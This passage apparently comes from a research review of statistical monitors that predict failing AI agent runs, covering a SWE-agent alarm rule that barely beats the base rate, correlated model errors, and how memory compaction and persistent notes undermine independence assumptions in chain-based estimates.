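The paper therefore tests a monitor with two simple rules, one based on how much the run cycles between states and one on how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor raises its alarm after 32% of the run on average. It flags 95.5% of failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms are correct. However, 84.3% of all runs fail, so an alarm on every run would be correct almost as often. The figures imply that the monitor flags about 94% of runs, including roughly 84% of the successful ones. Stopping every flagged run would save computing time but lose most of the agent's successful runs.

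*Taxi* gives reason to expect such monitors to struggle on some tasks. Models that reached opposite verdicts on the same warning had investigated it in almost the same way, with a similarity score only 0.022 lower than that of models that agreed. All four models were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of those 574 warnings came from a single repository whose official answers may themselves be wrong, but the pattern remained when that repository was excluded. In these runs the mistakes occur in the final judgement, so a model of the earlier steps can't detect them.

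Unusual behaviour wasn't a sign of failure there either. In the runs that were least likely under each agent's own chain, the agent looked in unusual places, such as test files and configuration, and in most of them it correctly decided that the code was not part of the live product.

### Memory that carries over between runs

The 20-step runs in *Taxi* and the 20-turn chats don't show what happens when an agent compacts a long context or retrieves notes from earlier runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges that turning a run into a chain merges situations that differ in memory and context, but its simulated agents have no memory or context.

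Compaction is the easier of the two to test if the log records when it happens. An analyst can split each state into *before compaction* and *after compaction* and compare the transition probabilities. The two versions of *error* will differ, for example, if the agent is more likely to repeat a failed command once the details of the first attempt have left its prompt.

Notes that persist from one run to the next cause a different problem. They make the runs dependent, and the statistical guarantees for estimated chains require independent runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a simple check for this. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs in a row all succeed with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. Suppose instead that 80% of the agents start with a correct note and always succeed, while the rest start with a wrong one and always fail. The overall success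 rate is still 80%, but now 80% of the agents succeed five times in a row. In that extreme case, five runs by one agent give no more information about the success rate than a single run.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces this kind of gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the notes cause it. Repeating the same tasks with the memory cleared before each run would distinguish between the two explanations.
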